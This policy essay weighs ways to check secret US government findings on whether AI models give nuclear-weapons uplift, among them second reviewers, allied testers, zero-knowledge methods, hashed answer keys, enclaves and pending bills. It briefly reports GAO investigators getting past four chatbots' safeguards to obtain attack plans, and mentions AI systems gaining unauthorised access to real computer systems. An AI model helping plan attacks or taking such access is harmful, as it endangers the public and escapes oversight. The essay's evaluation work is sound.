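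This argument is a good reason to trust what NNSA specialists conclude in private, and it probably outweighs the general worry that the government buys and promotes AI. It is a weaker reason to trust the public statement, because the specialists may not control it. Whatever they conclude, political officials could stop the NNSA from publishing, as they reportedly did with CAISI, or release only the findings that suit them.

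## Ways to check a secret determination

Outsiders can't tell a reviewer's honest mistake from an official's misleading summary, but the two need different remedies. Another cleared expert could find the mistake. A public record of who tested which model, and whether anybody disagreed, would make it harder for an official to issue a misleading summary without being caught. Methods from arms control and cryptography can solve some narrower problems, such as showing that the company released the same model the reviewers tested.

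### A second cleared reviewer

A second assessor with the right clearance could catch scoring errors by marking the same answers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, proposes an outside assessor for the classified cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

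Liu wants the Defense Department to give the job to *federally funded research and development centres*, which are private or university-run organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money but thinks both are manageable. Time may be the harder problem, because officials get access to a covered model at most 30 days before trusted partners do.

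These centres are more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* credits such centres with objective analysis, but also with a long-term partnership that "ensures alignment with government priorities". A centre can be both objective and aligned on a routine technical question, but this is harder when the sponsor badly wants a particular answer.

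Liu's proposal covers only cyber testing, but an equivalent for nuclear testing might be easier to arrange. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are themselves federally funded centres, and Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons work. The NNSA could have one laboratory test a model and mark the transcripts, then have another mark the same transcripts without seeing the first laboratory's marks. This would need no new clearances or buildings, and is probably the cheapest way to get a second opinion.

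How much a second opinion is worth depends on whether the two reviewers make different mistakes. Using the same invented numbers as before, one review of 1,000 models clears 20 dangerous ones and 810 harmless ones. A second reviewer who is equally good, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would catch 16 of those 20 and wrongly flag 81 of the 810. If both reviewers clear a model, the chance that it gives serious uplift is:

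4 ÷ (4 + 729) ≈ 0.5%

After one review, the chance was 2.4%. Suppose ten of the 20 dangerous models got through because the questions left out the step that mattered, and the second reviewer only re-marks answers to those questions. That reviewer can catch only eight of the 20, so 12 remain and the chance is about 1.6%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the second reviewer write new questions, which costs much more than re-marking. Two reviewers would also raise more false alarms. At least one of them would flag 171 of the 900 harmless models, compared with 90 for a single reviewer, and somebody would have to settle their disagreements.

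#### Other cleared bodies

The US government already has other ways of getting cleared outsiders to look at secret work.

| Body | What it could see | Error it would be most likely to catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second weapons laboratory or research centre | The model, the questions and the classified answers | Wrong marks, gaps in the questions | Its sponsor may have a stake in the answer |
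| JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists | Whatever the agency that commissions the study provides | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the results | Slow, and works only on request |
| A board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Any relevant record, if Congress gave it the power | Warnings that officials ignored | Needs a new law and its own specialists |
| Cleared congressional staff | Reports and briefings, rarely raw transcripts | A public summary that doesn't match the finding | Few weapons specialists, and they can't publish secrets |

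In 2006, JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' classified estimates of how long the plutonium cores of American warheads would last. Its unclassified summary agreed that most types should last at least a century. A JASON panel could similarly read a year's worth of security-cleared AI reviews, question the testers and publish a page on whether their conclusions are sound. This would come too late to affect any one release, but it might improve the next year's tests. JASON also depends on the agencies that hire it. In 2019 the Pentagon let its contract with JASON lapse, and the NNSA stepped in to keep the group going.

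Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's weapons plants. The board can't order the department to do anything, but it publishes its recommendations, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject them in public. A similar board for AI reviews could not stop a secretary from ignoring its advice, but the public would know when one did.

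Cleared congressional staff would cost the least, since committees already employ them and can ask for briefings. But the staff would hear about a test rather than score it themselves. A US official later qualified Senator Warner's account of what Mythos did to classified systems, which shows how easily a result from a briefing can reach the public without the rule used to score it.

### An allied government

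An allied tester would see the model itself and wouldn't take orders from the White House, so it would be a good check on errors that come from one government's habits or interests. Britain is the most plausible candidate. Its AI Security Institute has tested leading models since 2023 and can publish its findings even when its American counterpart can't. But it depends on the developers' goodwill. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

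It may also depend on the US government. The White House's request that both companies delay British testing became public on September 24, 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Reuters linked the request to a series of incidents in which AI systems had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This context gives some support to the official explanation that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first.

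Anthropic had already left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for Claude Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute, ITPro reported. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

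Whether the ally tests the model before release matters more than which government tests it first. If American officials take two weeks and the British then take two weeks, the launch is later, but the British can still check the American determination before release. If the British get the model on launch day, they can still correct the public record, but a developer is much less likely to withdraw a product than to delay one.

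UK AISI's published evaluations use unclassified material, so the useful British reviewers for nuclear weapons would be at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs the country's warheads. A 1958 agreement allows Britain and the United States to exchange weapon-design information, so British designers could check a model's answers against their own knowledge and discuss the secret parts with the NNSA. The British designers have worked with the Americans for decades and may share some of their mistaken assumptions, but they don't answer to the US president. This arrangement could already exist without outsiders knowing.

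### A public report with the dangerous detail removed

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a useful example on November 18, 2026. That spring, its investigators had posed as ordinary users to test whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the safeguards on all four activated at some point, but the investigators eventually got usable information from each.

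GAO published that finding, how it chose the chatbots, and what its tests could not establish. It withheld the prompts, methods and plans, and removed the chatbots' names from the detailed results. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the omissions were for safety. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Walsh describing a "rigorous internal debate" about publishing it.

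GAO also printed the companies' replies, so readers could follow the argument about its findings without seeing the prompts. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot and so had not measured uplift. GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its task, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the four products.

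Anthropic is right about uplift, because a plan that the investigators could have assembled just as quickly with a search engine would show none. But the finding that all four sets of safeguards failed doesn't depend on that comparison. Readers can work this out from the published report, whereas they would have no basis for challenging a bare statement that a model is above or below a threshold.

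OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, the requests that had produced 325 responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Outsiders can't repeat this comparison because the prompts were withheld. The report was also slow to come out, and by then all four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

GAO stated that the information it got was largely viable, but published neither the questions nor the answers. Readers therefore can't connect the statement to any particular claim, although it sounds like the kind of confirmation that the Energy Department's no-comment policy forbids. The NNSA could likewise report that a model answered some questions correctly in a broad field. This would be riskier in a narrow field, because people could put their own questions to the model and make a good guess at which answers were right. The NNSA would also have to name the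 model, since a determination about an anonymous model is of little use.

GAO has cleared staff and already audits the NNSA's other programmes. Congress could ask it to look at how the agency tests AI models, and to publish what it can.

### Proving that two things match

Arms inspectors have a problem similar to the public's. They need to be confident that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, which the owning country keeps secret. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, in which a machine measures the object, analyses the secret data internally and shows only a green or red light.

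Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why such machines are hard to agree on. The host has to be sure the machine doesn't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure nobody has rigged it. A published all-clear from a cleared review is much like the machine's green light, except that the public never gets to inspect the review process.

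Glaser and colleagues proposed a *zero-knowledge* method, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They illustrate it with marbles:

1. The host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number.
2. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in a pair start with the same large random number of marbles.
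3. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts them. If every pair matches, the tenth probably does too.
4. The host pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and the inspector counts the totals.
5. Equal totals mean equal bags. Because the inspector never learns how many marbles the last two buckets held at the start, the totals give away almost nothing about the bags.

A host who rigs one pair escapes detection only if the inspector leaves that pair uncounted, a one in ten chance. Three rounds with fresh buckets reduce that chance to one in 1,000.

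In the warhead version, neutron counts replace the marbles, and the inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead they already accept as genuine. The NNSA helped pay for the fuller account in *Nature* in 2014, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then showed with physical objects that detectors could confirm a match without revealing shape or composition. There is still no finished protocol for real inspections. Several years later, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* described the best design as an open problem.

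The method proves that two things are the same, but a reviewer of chatbot answers rarely wants to know that. There is no reference object for "an explanation that would help a bomb builder". Two engineers can describe the same repair in entirely different words, and a useless answer may differ from a useful one by a single digit.

Ordinary cryptography can check whether the company released the model that the reviewers tested. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing anything in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. If reviewers published the hash of the weights they tested, anyone with the released weights could calculate their hash and compare the two. For a closed model, that means the developer, its cloud provider or another government reviewer. The check would cost almost nothing and reveal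 nothing about weapons, but it would not cover tools or classifiers that the developer adds around the weights.

### Hashed answer keys

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, uses hashes to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers:

1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends an auditor only the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash their answers and return them.
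3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.
5. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

The auditor never learns the answers, and the developer learns only those the model could already produce. People without access to the answer key could therefore run the test, which would relieve a small pool of cleared experts of some of the work.

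The scheme fails for open-ended answers because a hash matches only identical text. If a question asked for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" would match, but "It's Canberra" would not. The scheme might work when the answer is the standard name of a chemical, but not when it is advice on why a part keeps cracking. No two experts would phrase that advice identically, so the auditor would drop the question in the third step and it would never reach the published test. Hashes also can't give partial marks, so a near miss is marked wrong just as complete nonsense is, although recognising a near miss is one of the main things a cleared reviewer can do.

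Answers also have to be hard to guess. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. If there are 10,000 plausible answers, one core would try them all in about a week, and 1,000 rented cores would take about ten minutes. Someone could shorten the search by using a chatbot to rank the most likely answers first. Bricman acknowledges this and notes that the published questions could also draw attention to dangerous subjects, and that a developer could lie about its score.

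A more basic objection to publishing hashed answers about nuclear weapons is that anyone with a correct guess could hash it, see the match and have official confirmation of a secret. The no-comment policy exists to prevent that, so the Energy Department could hardly publish such a test. The scheme looks more usable in parts of biology and chemistry, where more of the answers are public.

### Secure enclaves

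A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts the data it is processing, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces a signed hash of the software it is running. A developer and an evaluator can approve each other's code, check the hash to confirm that the enclave is running it, load the model and the questions, and receive only the results they agreed on.

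Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a company's proprietary model in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators ran unpublished prompts, some about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google didn't see the prompts, and the evaluators didn't get the model's weights. An earlier trial, by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

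Unlike a hashed key, an enclave can handle open-ended answers. In the pilot, staff at AVERI, a non-profit that researches AI auditing, decrypted and graded the model's responses, but the enclave did not check their grading. In a nuclear test run this way, a cleared person would still have to read each answer and decide whether it was dangerous.

The extra computing is under 5%, according to a figure that Trask and colleagues take from the chipmaker Nvidia. They found that the legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. The pilot also required some trust in Google, which kept part of its code closed to inspection and whose own services helped to verify the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this, but a weapons agency might not. Flash Lite is also a small model, and the largest models would need many enclaves working together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) said the technique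 would need to become significantly more efficient before anyone could use it on frontier systems.

The NNSA needs this secrecy less than most evaluators do, because it can already hide its questions by running a model on its own accredited computers. It might gain more from the signed record. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in enclaves and posting the signed results in a public registry, where readers could confirm that a result came from a particular model and test. If an official later changed a fail to a pass, the new result would not match the registry.

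If even the result were secret, the agency could publish a hash of its finished report on the day the reviewers signed it. A judge or congressional committee that later obtained the report could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since. This check would not detect badly chosen questions or poor judgement about what the score means.

### A minimum public statement

Most of these remedies need new staff, access or software. An agency would need almost none of these to publish a short standard statement after each review. A statement with seven items would cover most of what outsiders now have to guess.

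| Item | What the agency would publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, snapshot, hash of the weights, and whether safeguards were on | Whether the company released the model that reviewers tested |
| Date | When testing began and ended | Whether the review came before release and how long it took |
| Scope | Broad subjects, number of questions, and subjects left out | Whether an all-clear covers nuclear weapons at all |
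| Reviewer | Agency, number of people, specialities, and any second reviewer | Whether anyone independent marked the answers |
| Threshold | A general definition, like those OpenAI and Anthropic publish | Whether two determinations mean the same thing |
| Result category | Below the threshold, at or above it, not ruled out, or withheld | Whether the developer's decision fits the finding |
| Dissent | Whether any reviewer disagreed, without secret reasons | Whether officials are presenting a close call as a clear one |

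A complete statement, here for an invented model, might read: "NNSA staff tested the March 3 snapshot of Model X, without safeguards, from March 10 to 28. Six reviewers from two laboratories asked 240 questions about weapon design and none about obtaining material. They found the model below the threshold, with one dissent." A reader would learn that the finding doesn't cover obtaining material, which is probably the biggest barrier to building a bomb.

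Officials would be most tempted to leave out dissent. In 2002, American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought it probably didn't. The classified estimate recorded the department's view, but the public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed without naming their department. The dissenters turned out to be right, and readers might have given their view more weight if they had known whose it was.

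The result is the only item that an agency could hint at by staying silent about one model. The agency could get around this by publishing a statement for every review and marking the result "withheld" for some randomly chosen models that passed, as well as for those that failed. With the invented numbers used earlier, if the agency withheld half of the passing results, a model with a withheld result would have only a 15% chance of providing serious uplift. People would have to trust that the choice was random. The agency could publish the other six items even if it never released a result.

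Existing agreements don't require any of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Commerce Department's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Developers could supply part of the statement themselves, unless their agreements forbid it. Anthropic, for example, knows which snapshots it has given the NNSA and when, and could list the snapshots and dates in a system card.

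### Bills that would require testing

An agency can't report on a model it never receives, and developers can still refuse to provide one. Several bills before Congress in 2026 would change that or give the Energy Department a larger role in testing.

| Proposal | Who would test | Would developers have to take part? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Yes, before deployment | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
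| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department's national laboratories, for nuclear risks | Yes, if they have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Senate leaders' negotiations | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary | Yes | Under discussion, September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department's centre, with a testbed shared with Energy | Not for testing, but they would have to report serious incidents | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
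| Future of AI Innovation Act | Testbeds using Energy Department laboratories | No | Reintroduced in the Senate |

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote the Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up an evaluation programme at the Energy Department, including classified testing, and fine developers that deployed an advanced model without complying. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the two were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill, most likely this one, though they have sponsored others together. Congress had evidently not passed the Act by November 18, when Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the GAO report, was still calling for a law on AI safety threats.

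The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, comes closest to the NNSA's existing work. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the laboratories would test whether a system could generate sensitive nuclear information or behave deceptively, and large developers would have to provide secure access. The Energy Department would report to Congress within a year and then annually for the rest of the seven-year programme.

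If every large developer had to take part, outsiders would at least know that a review had happened. But the reports would cover trends, capabilities and risks across the programme, so readers might learn nothing about any one model. The $2 billion threshold would also miss a cheaply built model, even if it was good at physics. A law could require the minimum statement for each model at very little extra cost.

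A plan under discussion in the Senate would give the main role to the Commerce Department instead. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks on letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model, with companies able to challenge the decision. Court review would be a real check on a false or retaliatory warning, because a judge can examine classified evidence in private. It would not catch a mistaken all-clear, because no company would challenge one.

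The other two proposals are milder. The discussion draft would establish the Commerce Department's centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Associated Press put the centre's current budget at $10 million a year. The Senate's testbed bill would use the Energy Department's laboratories to study what AI systems can and can't do, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports, but its standards would be voluntary.

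None of these is likely to happen soon. Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough, so he might well refuse to sign a new law. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety and wants to look at requiring more rigorous testing.
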